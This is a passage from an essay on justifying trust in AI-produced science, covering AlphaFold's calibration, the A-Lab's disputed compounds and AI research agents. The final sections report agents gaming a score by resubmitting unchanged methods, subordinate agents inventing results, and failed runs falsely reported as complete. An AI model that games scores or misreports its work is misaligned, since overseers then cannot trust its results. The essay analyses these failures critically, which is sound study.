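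The CASP17 conference took place in Rome at the end of November 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team ran several prediction programs in parallel and selected among their outputs. The news came from the supercomputer centre and includes rankings but no accuracy figures. A team can come first on immune complexes and still get most of them wrong, so the rankings don't show whether the plateau has ended.

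Even full accuracy figures from CASP17 would be hard to compare with older ones. The organisers told experimenters that a protein AlphaFold 3 already models well is probably not worth submitting. The success rate could therefore be lower than in 2024 just because the targets were harder.

### Confidence scores

AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The test compares a prediction with an experimental structure by measuring how many of the distances between a residue and nearby atoms match, within set tolerances. AlphaFold estimates the result of this test before anyone has done the experiment. Users treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence and 70 or more as at least moderate.

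Because the test involves only nearby atoms, a protein with two domains could rightly get high scores throughout even if AlphaFold had joined the domains at the wrong angle. A separate score, the predicted aligned error (PAE), covers the domains' relative positions. For residues i and j, the PAE is AlphaFold's estimate of the error in j's position, in ångströms, when the predicted and true structures are aligned at i. If the PAE is low within each domain but high between them, a biologist can rely on the shape of each domain but not on how the domains are arranged.

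For complexes, people usually condense the PAE into a single number between 0 and 1, the ipTM. Start with one residue, and let each residue in the other chains contribute

1 / (1 + (PAE/d)²)

where d is a distance that depends on the size of the complex. A PAE of d contributes 0.5, and a PAE of 2d contributes only 0.2. Averaging the contributions gives a score for the starting residue, and the ipTM is the highest score that any starting residue gets.

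An ipTM of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if the score is calibrated. Suppose 100 predictions score 0.9 and 70 are right, while another 100 score 0.3 and 30 are right. The gap between score and success rate is 20 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the average gap is 10 points.

Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, ran this kind of test on AlphaFold 3's predictions for 1,257 complexes of an antibody with its antigen, the molecule it binds. They counted a prediction as a success if the surfaces where the molecules meet matched the experimental structure to a high standard. When read as the probability of success, the ipTM differed from the actual success rate by an average of 33 percentage points and overstated how good the predictions were. It still ranked predictions very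 well, because a randomly chosen success had a higher ipTM than a randomly chosen failure about 93% of the time. A laboratory could therefore use the ipTM to choose which complexes to study first, but would badly overestimate how many predictions were right if it read the ipTM as a probability.

DeepMind never designed the ipTM as a probability, so this is not a fault in AlphaFold. Sagadinov and colleagues converted it into one using isotonic regression, which fits success rates to scores so that a higher score never gets a lower rate. If four equal groups, in order of score, had success rates of 10%, 50%, 40% and 90%, the method would merge the middle two and give new predictions in that score range a probability of 45%. The conversion reduced the average gap for antibody complexes from 33 points to just over 1.

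### Confident predictions and X-ray data

Most assessments compare a prediction with the model in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. But a difference between the two does not always mean that AlphaFold is wrong. In X-ray crystallography, the experimenter computes a map of where the electrons are in a crystal and fits atoms to it. Where the map is unclear, atoms may be fitted in the wrong place, and some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold's predictions might be better than the deposited models.

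Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by comparing AlphaFold's predictions and the models deposited in the PDB with the maps. They recomputed the maps from X-ray data in recent PDB entries, without using any information from the deposited models, and kept the 102 best. They had used AlphaFold's predictions as starting points for the maps, so any leftover bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

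The deposited models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the mismatch came from predictions that were slightly stretched or bent overall, but correcting for this raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far the residues in the predictions were from their positions in the deposited models. For comparison, they did the same for pairs of experimental structures of the same protein from two different kinds of crystal.

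| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å | Share of residues in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% | 86% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% | 10% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% | 2% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% | 2% |
| Same protein in two kinds of crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% | – |

AlphaFold's confidence score is informative, because errors become larger and more common as it falls. But one in ten residues predicted with very high confidence was off by more than 2 Å, twice the rate at which two experimental structures of the same protein differ by that much. The figures for the lower confidence bands are less certain because the sample contained few residues in them.

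AlphaFold also made errors in the side chains, which stick out from the protein's backbone and do much of its chemistry. Terwilliger and colleagues attached AlphaFold's side chains to the experimental backbone so that backbone errors would not count against them. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% of all the side chains clearly contradicted the map. The researchers expect the true error rate to be between those figures. Between pairs of experimental structures, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%.

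These errors were about as common in the residues that mattered most. Papers about the 102 structures mentioned 733 residues by name, usually because they had some function, and the predicted side chains of 53 of them, also 7%, conflicted with the map.

How much the errors matter depends on what a biologist wants to do. A median error of 1.1 Å is tolerable when comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å, but may be too large for working out how a drug fits into a pocket.

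### Where predictions still fail

The weaknesses found in recent tests mostly involve a protein's surroundings and a shortage of related data. Antibodies are an example of both. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* (Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson, 2026) attributes AlphaFold 2's lower accuracy on them to the lack of a co-evolutionary signal. An antibody and its target have not adapted to each other over millions of years, so their sequences contain few paired changes for AlphaFold to use. CASP's organisers call immune complexes a major failure area for deep learning.

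They also report that predicted structures of proteins with small bound molecules, such as drugs, are often less accurate than experimentally determined structures, especially when few similar examples exist. Predictions of RNA and DNA structures fail badly when nobody has determined a related structure.

Another difficulty is that many proteins have more than one shape. In one of Terwilliger and colleagues' cases, AlphaFold's prediction didn't match the map at a point where the map had a break. The break suggested that the chain took several positions there, and the prediction could have been one of the less common ones. In another, two copies of a protein exchange parts when they pair up, but AlphaFold predicted a single compact chain. CASP17 had a category for sets of alternative shapes, in which entrants had to predict more than one structure or match several kinds of low-resolution data.

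AlphaFold's predictions for mutated proteins also call for caution. AlphaFold relies on related sequences, which stay almost the same when one amino acid changes. The predicted structure may therefore barely change even if the mutation would make the real protein unfold. A high confidence score for the normal protein is not evidence that AlphaFold would detect this effect.

### Acceptance with a label

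Structural biologists have neither rejected these predictions nor given them the status of experimental results. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which is separate from the PDB, now offers over 260 million of them. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, manages the database. Google broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026, but updates to the database were still being announced in September.

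Each prediction also comes with confidence scores. CASP's organisers write that a model without reliable and detailed accuracy estimates is "of very limited value". The scores let a biologist accept part of a prediction without accepting the rest, since a badly predicted loop on one side of a protein need not make the other side wrong. This is rarely possible with a proof, because one failed lemma in a chain leaves the theorem unproved.

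The third condition concerns how predictions are used. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating them as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and verifying the details by experiment, especially those involving anything AlphaFold did not take into account. In *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) also defend the continuing need for experiments, while calling the new methods transformative.

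Crystallographers can use a prediction without first deciding whether to believe it. Their measurements lack the phases, which are needed to compute an electron density map, but a model that closely resembles the protein can supply a first estimate of them. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions have done this even when every model based on the PDB had failed. The two main software packages convert pLDDT into an estimate of error for each part of the model. The crystallographer then rebuilds the structure and tests it against the measured data, including some held back from the rebuilding. Similarly, the search programs in the Kepler proof did not have to be trusted, because HOL Light checked their results.

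AlphaFold's opacity does little harm in such cases, as with the language model that found the cap set of 512 strings. It matters more when a biologist relies on a prediction that nobody intends to test, and with 260 million predictions, most must go untested.

*AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, in The Scientist, reports that in 2026 a project involving DeepMind, the chip maker NVIDIA and EMBL-EBI added almost two million "high-confidence" complexes to the AlphaFold database. Users can read too much into that label, because Sagadinov and colleagues' results show that a fixed cutoff on a confidence score isn't enough to work out what proportion of the selected complexes are right. The label would be more useful if it gave a tested success rate and the kind of complex used in the test.

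### Computational reliabilism

If nobody will test a prediction, the grounds for believing it have to come from AlphaFold's record. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if that person, by nature, could never know them all. He was writing about computer simulations, which run through more steps than anyone could follow. Slides titled *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* quote his 2004 conclusion that computational science must stop insisting on transparency. He left open what should replace transparency.

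Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, propose a replacement called computational reliabilism. It is a version of process reliabilism, a theory from the philosopher Alvin Goldman on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Researchers may then believe the output of an opaque program if they have evidence that the program is reliable, even though they can't survey its steps. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence, and all of them can be applied to AlphaFold:

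- Verification and validation: programmers check that the code does the calculation they intended, and scientists compare its results with measurements. CASP is a form of validation.
- Robustness: people vary the assumptions or the method and see whether the answer stays the same, for example by running several prediction programs on one protein.
- A history of successes and failures, such as the cases in which crystallographers could or couldn't use a prediction to compute a map.
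- Expert knowledge, as when a structural biologist recognises an impossible bond angle.

On this view, trust in AlphaFold is based on evidence about its performance. Burge's entitlement does not require such evidence, but Duede and Davey would not extend it to a trained model. A reliabilist can therefore accept AlphaFold's predictions without calling it a rational source or claiming that anyone knows the structures a priori.

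Julian Newman thinks opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering and that well-designed programs don't have it. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering hides details on purpose. Better engineering would help even less with AlphaFold, because no engineer wrote its weights. Durán has since extended computational reliabilism from simulations to algorithms in general.

But Durán and Formanek's analysis doesn't fully cover the way AlphaFold is opaque. They treat the steps of a computation as steps in an argument for its result, and define opacity as being unable to access and survey them all. A person with unlimited time could survey every multiplication in an AlphaFold run and still have no argument that the protein has the predicted shape, whereas surveying the steps of Appel and Haken's program would have amounted to reading a proof. The record is therefore more important for AlphaFold,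 because even someone who could survey every step would have no other basis for judging the prediction.

Humphreys objected to reliabilism that a process with an excellent average record can still make rare errors too serious to tolerate. A face-recognition system might identify the right suspect nearly every time but occasionally pick out an innocent person. Reliabilists can answer that the required reliability depends on how much harm an error would do. Biologists who follow Terwilliger and colleagues' advice already apply this principle when they use a prediction to plan an experiment but confirm the position of a side chain before designing a drug around it.

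### Proteins unlike those already tested

A more troublesome objection is that AlphaFold's record comes from proteins that may be unlike the next one. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, the table implies that about 13% of residues were off by more than 2 Å. In AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins, however, only 36% of residues have a pLDDT above 90, and 42% are below 70. If the table's error rates held for those bands, about 42% of the residues would be off by more than 2 Å. That estimate isn't a real error rate, because many low-scoring regions probably have no fixed shape to compare with the prediction. But applying the sample's 13% to human proteins would be far too optimistic.

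AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, makes this much less of a problem, because a biologist can look up the record for residues with the same score instead of relying on AlphaFold's average record. DeepMind found that pLDDT was as likely to be too low as too high, with a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual accuracy. CASP's organisers say that teams' accuracy estimates for their own predicted structures have been consistently reliable.

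But the relation between score and accuracy can change from one collection of complexes to another. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted their correction to the ipTM on 1,922 complexes, then applied it unchanged to 304 experimentally supported complexes from the AlphaFold database. For a medium standard of quality, the correction increased the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 9 points to 16. For the high standard, it reduced the gap from 31 points to 8, and a biologist could not have known in advance whether the correction would help or hurt.

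They also found that the problem can be fixed by refitting the correction on a small number of complexes from the new collection. About 30 were enough to reduce the average gap at the acceptable and medium standards, and fewer were enough at the high standard. For reliabilism, this means a record can be extended to a new kind of case if somebody does a modest number of experiments there. Determining 30 structures can take a lot of work, but far less than determining thousands.

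Biologists can also get some warning that a protein is unlike the tested ones by counting its known relatives before running AlphaFold. CASP's organisers list proteins with few relatives among the critical weaknesses of current methods. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how different a new mathematical problem is from those a language model has already solved.

CASP has tested about 1,300 targets in sixteen rounds, most of them before AlphaFold existed, while the database holds 260 million predictions. CASP can also only use proteins whose structures have been determined by experiment. Biologists most need predictions for proteins that resist experiment, and whatever makes those proteins hard to study in the laboratory may also make them hard to predict. Neither refitting nor counting a protein's relatives can fill this gap in the record.

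## The A-Lab's claims of new materials

CASP's assessors compare AlphaFold's predictions with structures people have determined by experiment. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, also automates the experiment and uses its own programs to check whether it worked. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Other chemists soon disputed that the compounds were new and, in most cases, that the A-Lab had made them. The corrected version of the paper replaces "novel" with "inorganic" in the title and gives lower figures.

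| | As published in 2023 | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes tried | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |

The original paper also mentioned a success rate of 78%. To get it, the team counted as successes two compounds that people had made after the A-Lab failed to make them, and left out three targets whose predicted stability they had come to doubt.

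### From a computed crystal to a verdict

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystals with properties computed from quantum mechanics. A compound is predicted to be stable if it could not lower its energy by splitting into other compounds. The team accepted targets that passed this test or very narrowly failed it. They excluded compounds listed in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which catalogues structures known from experiments. They also excluded compositions that appeared in a handbook or a large set of published syntheses. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 should survive in air, and the team chose those with readily available ingredients.

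A model trained on 33,343 published procedures then proposed recipes by analogy. For a phosphate of magnesium and nickel, for example, it found a similar phosphate of barium and magnesium and replaced the barium ingredient with nickel oxide. A second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray measurement.

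X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal at angles that depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms, so a powder gives a pattern of peaks that helps to identify it. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds containing the same elements. Another program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, in which it calculated the pattern that a proposed mixture should give and adjusted the mixture's details until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise it tried another recipe, and another program used the failed reactions to suggest better ingredients.

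The robots were reliable. In the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues report faults in about 3.9% of operations over a year and a half and 2,455 samples. But the figure covers faults such as a dropped crucible or a lost connection, not samples that the programs misidentified.

The refinement program had been tested much less. The team trained it on eight patterns from a single compound, rewarding it for reducing a single measure of overall mismatch. It then correctly estimated the proportions in three mixtures of two other compounds. Those tests did not show whether it would detect an incorrectly proposed compound.

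### What the re-analysis found

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 claimed compounds, including the two that people had made. The work came from the groups of Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London. The researchers did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from the published graphs and refitted some with the same software the A-Lab had used. For most of the others, they named known compounds that could explain the main peaks.

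In seven of the 43 cases, even the A-Lab team had classed the result as a partial success, with the target making up less than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues looked for four kinds of error in the other 36, and some had more than one:

- In 18 cases the fit was so poor, often missing strong peaks, that it was not evidence for anything.
- In 8 cases the structure used in the fit was not the structure that had been predicted.
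- In 24 cases the prediction had different metal atoms in a regular order, but the data did not show that order, and chemists already knew a disordered version.
- In 3 cases the compound was already in the ICSD.

Only one of the 36 had none of these errors. One of the poor fits was for an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin. Leeman and colleagues explained its pattern much better as a mixture of two unreacted ingredients and two known compounds. In their analysis, the known compound closest to the target made up only 21% of the sample.

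The most common error was overlooking disorder, which is easiest to see in Mg₃NiO₄. Magnesium oxide is a cubic lattice of alternating magnesium and oxygen atoms. If nickel replaces a quarter of the magnesium, the crystal is ordered when the nickel occupies the same position in every repeating unit, and disordered when it is scattered at random. The Materials Project predicted the ordered version. Ignoring the oxygen, this version has layers of pure magnesium alternating with layers that are half nickel. At an angle of about 21.1°, X-ray reflections from neighbouring layers are exactly out of step, so they cancel if the layers are alike but leave a peak if the layers differ. The measured X-ray pattern had no such peak.

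The size of the repeating unit shows what the sample was instead. It is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, and changes roughly in proportion as one metal replaces the other. The sample's value was 4.203 Å, about 26% of the way from the first to the second, which is very close to the intended 25% nickel. So the metals had combined in the right proportions, but into a disordered mixture that chemists had studied for many years. (This was one of the two compounds that people made, by regrinding and reheating a sample after the A-Lab had failed.)

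In other cases, the X-ray measurements could hardly have distinguished an ordered compound from a disordered one. Tin, indium and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the diffraction pattern barely changes when they swap places. This problem affected several of the five lead antimony oxides that the A-Lab reported. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. For an oxide of magnesium, vanadium and copper, order would have produced a new peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

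Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made at most three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, and that none was new because other people had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. This is a strict standard for novelty, since one of the three, CaFe₂P₂O₉, appeared in print as a newly found mineral only after the A-Lab team had submitted their paper. Its discovery elsewhere is good evidence for the prediction, even though the team could no longer claim the compound as new.

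### The correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab team first replied that the laboratory falls short of human standards but can quickly show that a substance can be made. A formal correction did not appear until 2026, when Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in *Author Correction* that readers had misinterpreted the claims of novelty, and that the compounds were meant to be "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". That is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which said that, to the authors' knowledge, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

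The team also refitted all the patterns by hand. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They upheld 36 of these and found the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. Szymanski and colleagues say that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. But they count a disordered version as the target, and they note that many samples contained a lot of other material.

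These 36 are a different set from the 36 in Leeman and colleagues' table, so the two analyses contradict each other less than they seem to from the numbers alone. If a disordered version counts as a success, many of the 24 cases of missing disorder are no longer failures. The two groups still disagree about some of the poor fits. The A-Lab team had the original data while their critics had only graphs, but the team was checking its own claim.

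Counting disordered versions is reasonable when testing whether a recipe combines certain elements into a certain framework, but not when testing whether the predicted crystal exists. Leeman and colleagues point out that order affects magnetism, conductivity and catalysis, which are often the reasons for wanting a new material.

The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related compound for 44 of the 57 targets. The A-Lab had reported making 36 of those 44 (82%), but only four of the 13 for which the team found no earlier report (31%). Most of its apparent successes were therefore the same as, or close to, materials that people had already made, and Leeman and colleagues dispute the evidence for all four of the others.

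The A-Lab is still running. In 2026 members of the team published a program that evaluates several possible explanations of an X-ray pattern. The conference abstract *A-Lab* (Recatala Gomez, 2026) describes the laboratory's use for battery materials.

### A judge that shares the prediction's assumptions

The robots did make compounds, often with the intended composition. The serious mistake was in identifying them. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because its calculations can't put three-quarters of a magnesium atom and a quarter of a nickel atom in one position. Ways of approximating disorder exist, but according to Leeman and colleagues the project doesn't use them. The A-Lab took each target's structure from this database and had no earlier experimental reports of the targets. So when a sample was a disordered version of its target, the closest match available to the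 program was likely to be the ordered target.

People also contributed to the mistake. When an automated fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version by hand and still recorded a success. The 71% therefore measured how often a sample resembled the prediction, assuming order didn't matter, rather than how often the predicted crystal had formed.

Suppose that 70 of 100 samples have the right composition and framework. A program that can't recognise disorder reports a success rate of 70% whether all 70 are ordered or all 70 are disordered. For disordered versions, f, the share of false claims that pass a check in the earlier calculation, would be close to 1, even if the program correctly rejected every other kind of failure.

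Making more compounds would not have exposed this. With 58 targets, a 71% success rate has a statistical uncertainty of about 6 percentage points. Testing 5,800 targets would have reduced that to about 0.6 points, but the A-Lab would still have been measuring the wrong quantity.

Repeated attempts can make a false success more likely. The A-Lab kept working on a target after a reported failure and stopped after a reported success, so it had no chance to discover that a success was false. It tried about six recipes per target on average. If the program wrongly passed 10% of failed samples, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in six failed attempts would be 47%. Any system that keeps trying until it passes its own check has this problem, including one that revises a paper until an AI reviewer accepts it.

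### Checks that would have caught it

A specialist could have found the fault without repeating all 355 experiments, by auditing a few of the claimed successes chosen at random. If 24 of 36 have the disorder error, as Leeman and colleagues found, the chance that a random five include none of them is only about 0.2%. A common error takes very few checks to find, although ruling out rare ones takes hundreds, as with OpenAI's manuscripts. The sample has to be random because a disordered compound can fit very well, and so can be missed by looking at patterns by hand when the automated fit is poor, as the A-Lab team did. The auditor also has to check whether a known material would explain the data, not just whether the target does.

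A second method of analysis helps only if it can detect the difference in question. Another X-ray analysis program with the same list of candidates would probably have made the same mistake. Measuring the chemical composition would have helped with a claimed phosphate of calcium and nickel, whose X-ray pattern is almost identical to that of a known phosphate without calcium. But it can't distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one with the same elements in the same proportions. Neutrons can sometimes distinguish them when X-rays can't, and earlier chemists had used neutrons to find partial order in similar phosphates. The A-Lab team did measure composition to explain one failure, in which much of the phosphorus had evaporated, but their published account of the successes relies on X-rays.

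The A-Lab team could also have slipped known materials in among the samples. For example, someone could have made one of the disordered lead antimony oxides from the 1980s and had the program analyse it as a possible new compound. If the program had reported the ordered target, the team would have learned that the program couldn't distinguish the two. Thirty-five such samples would have added only about a tenth to the A-Lab's work. As with CASP's blind targets, the system under test would not have had the answers. But designers who have overlooked disorder may not think to include a disordered sample, so it would be better to draw the test materials at random from the ICSD, which contains many disordered compounds.

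The easiest check would have been to write down, before each synthesis, what would make the product new and what evidence would show it. The A-Lab's criterion was roughly that the compound was missing from the ICSD and a few other sources. But an ordered structure can be missing from a catalogue that contains its disordered version under a slightly different formula. Leeman and colleagues recommend saying how a material differs from known ones and then giving evidence for that difference. For Mg₃NiO₄, the difference was its ordered structure, and the evidence would have been a peak near 21.1°. For the oxide of magnesium, vanadium and copper, the evidence would have been a peak at 9.3°, and writing that down would have made it clear that a scan starting at 10° would miss it.

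## Studies carried out by AI research agents

People decided what the A-Lab should try to make and what would count as success, but an AI research agent can make more of these decisions itself. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser and a computer. It can choose a study's data and methods, run the analysis and write the paper. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes such software from a true "AI scientist", which would also have to revise its hypotheses in response to results.

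A proof assistant's kernel cannot check a study carried out by an AI research agent, because the study's conclusion is a judgement about what the data show. Readers who want to rely on the study need to know whether the agent chose suitable data, made fair comparisons and drew only conclusions that its results support.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers referee the results. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is working on data unlike what it was given before. The agents could not have found either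 paper online or seen it in training. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one bug, which was in the software that ran the agents. The referees still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

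The referees objected mainly to the agents' judgement. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who refereed the personas paper, thought that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. In the other paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Its referee, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

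The logs show that both agents gave up on ideas too early. The first had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The second used small tests to reject six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then spent much of the remaining time on a paper about why nothing worked. Small tests can easily miss a real effect, so these failures are weak evidence that all six approaches are useless.

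Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the lead agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subordinate agents invented or misdescribed results five times, but the lead agents caught every case. The studies were complete but not good enough to accept.

Two papers are a small sample, and the referees, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the researchers who designed the test disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes, though newer models may do better. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

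### Research with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in a study where a program could score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. An agent would devise a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour, and send the trained model to a separate program for testing. The agents knew the names of the tests but never saw the questions.

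For each test, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would get 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The program then took the geometric mean over three to five tests by multiplying the results and taking the corresponding root. Results of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't get a good score by ignoring one of the tests. The program also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

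For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the agents didn't know about. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for more testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in most of the simulated conversations used as a final check.

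For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for the same tests. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the highest of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The hidden test avoids this problem because nobody had chosen the top method for its score there.

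Some agents cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some cheating. The three researchers, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to score.

The claim that a method improves a model's score on certain tests is easy to check, because anyone can train a model with the method and run the tests. The agent might be wrong about why the method works, but that wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to use it. Mathematicians could likewise check the cap set of 512 strings without knowing how a language model had found it. But when an agent concludes that no signal inside a model can detect unfamiliar data, the study is the only evidence, and no test result will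 show that the agent tried the wrong signals.

Scored research still requires judgement, but people can make the necessary decisions once, in advance. Chen and colleagues chose the behaviours and the tests and kept one test hidden, and those decisions applied to all 1,601 attempts. The decisions mattered a great deal, because when agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not carry over to others. A system trained to pass a badly chosen set of tests could look safe but behave badly in use.

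The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that scoring made the difference, but ScientistTwo, a Google system that also uses Claude Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments, is a similar case (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). It worked on problems from 107 conference papers, each with a dataset and a measure of success, and reportedly improved on the published method in 86. Human reviewers read 33 of its papers and rated them on a par with accepted ones. Most of this evidence comes from the system's developers.

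### What rerunning the code repeats

Both of the rejected papers came with code to reproduce their results. A reader who ran it should get the same numbers as the agents, but that would not make the papers any better. Rerunning the code is still useful because it shows whether the reported numbers came from it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. But validating a study means finding out whether its conclusion is true, and a rerun will repeat several kinds of mistakes that could make the conclusion false.

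Rerunning a study repeats any bad choice of data or method. If an agent hand-picked the traits for a study of personas, every rerun will use the same traits.

Rerunning an agent's code also fails to detect selective reporting. Suppose an agent tries twenty analyses of data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to find one. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If the agent publishes only that analysis, rerunning its code will reproduce the finding every time. The agents that resubmitted unchanged methods exploited chance in much the same way. Running a method again with new random choices would expose a lucky score, but an exact rerun would just reproduce it.

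An agent can also misread the data. For example, a survey might record satisfaction from 1 to 5 and use 9 for "no answer". If ninety people give answers that average 3 and ten don't answer, an agent that treats the 9s as ratings will report an average of 3.6. Anyone who reruns its program will get the same wrong average.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress. Some of the agents wrote one program to calculate lower bounds for optimisation problems and another to check them, and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After the agents repaired it, only 188 of the original bounds passed. The other 81 were no longer justified, though nobody showed that any bound was false. Rerunning the original checking program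 would have confirmed all 269.

To validate a result, someone has to change a part of the study that might be wrong. They can collect new data, have another analyst start from the raw files, or run the analysis on data where they already know the answer. Chen and colleagues did this with their hidden test. For the study of unfamiliar data, someone could try the rejected signals on larger, real datasets. Such checks take more work than a rerun and require enough knowledge of the subject to see which choices look doubtful.

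An agent's own report is a poor substitute for human reproduction. In a 2026 study that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, ten models attempted scientific workflows using the same software, and 641 of the 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

### Human and AI reviewers

Peer review is supposed to catch bad choices and overstated conclusions, but its decisions depend partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. In older trials cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript. In one of these trials, 68% of 203 reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the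 conclusions, the same problem Nguyen complained about in the agent's paper.

Agents make selective reporting a bigger problem because they can produce papers cheaply. Someone who submits many weak papers has a good chance of getting at least one through review by luck, and can then announce it without mentioning the failures. In 2025, one of three papers by an agent called the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, but people had selected the three from its output. In a more recent study that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, ten of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers then found invented or unsupported claims among those ten.

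AI reviewers did fairly well on the two rejected papers. Each agent could send drafts to a separate copy of the model instructed to act as a referee. In about fifteen rounds, this referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

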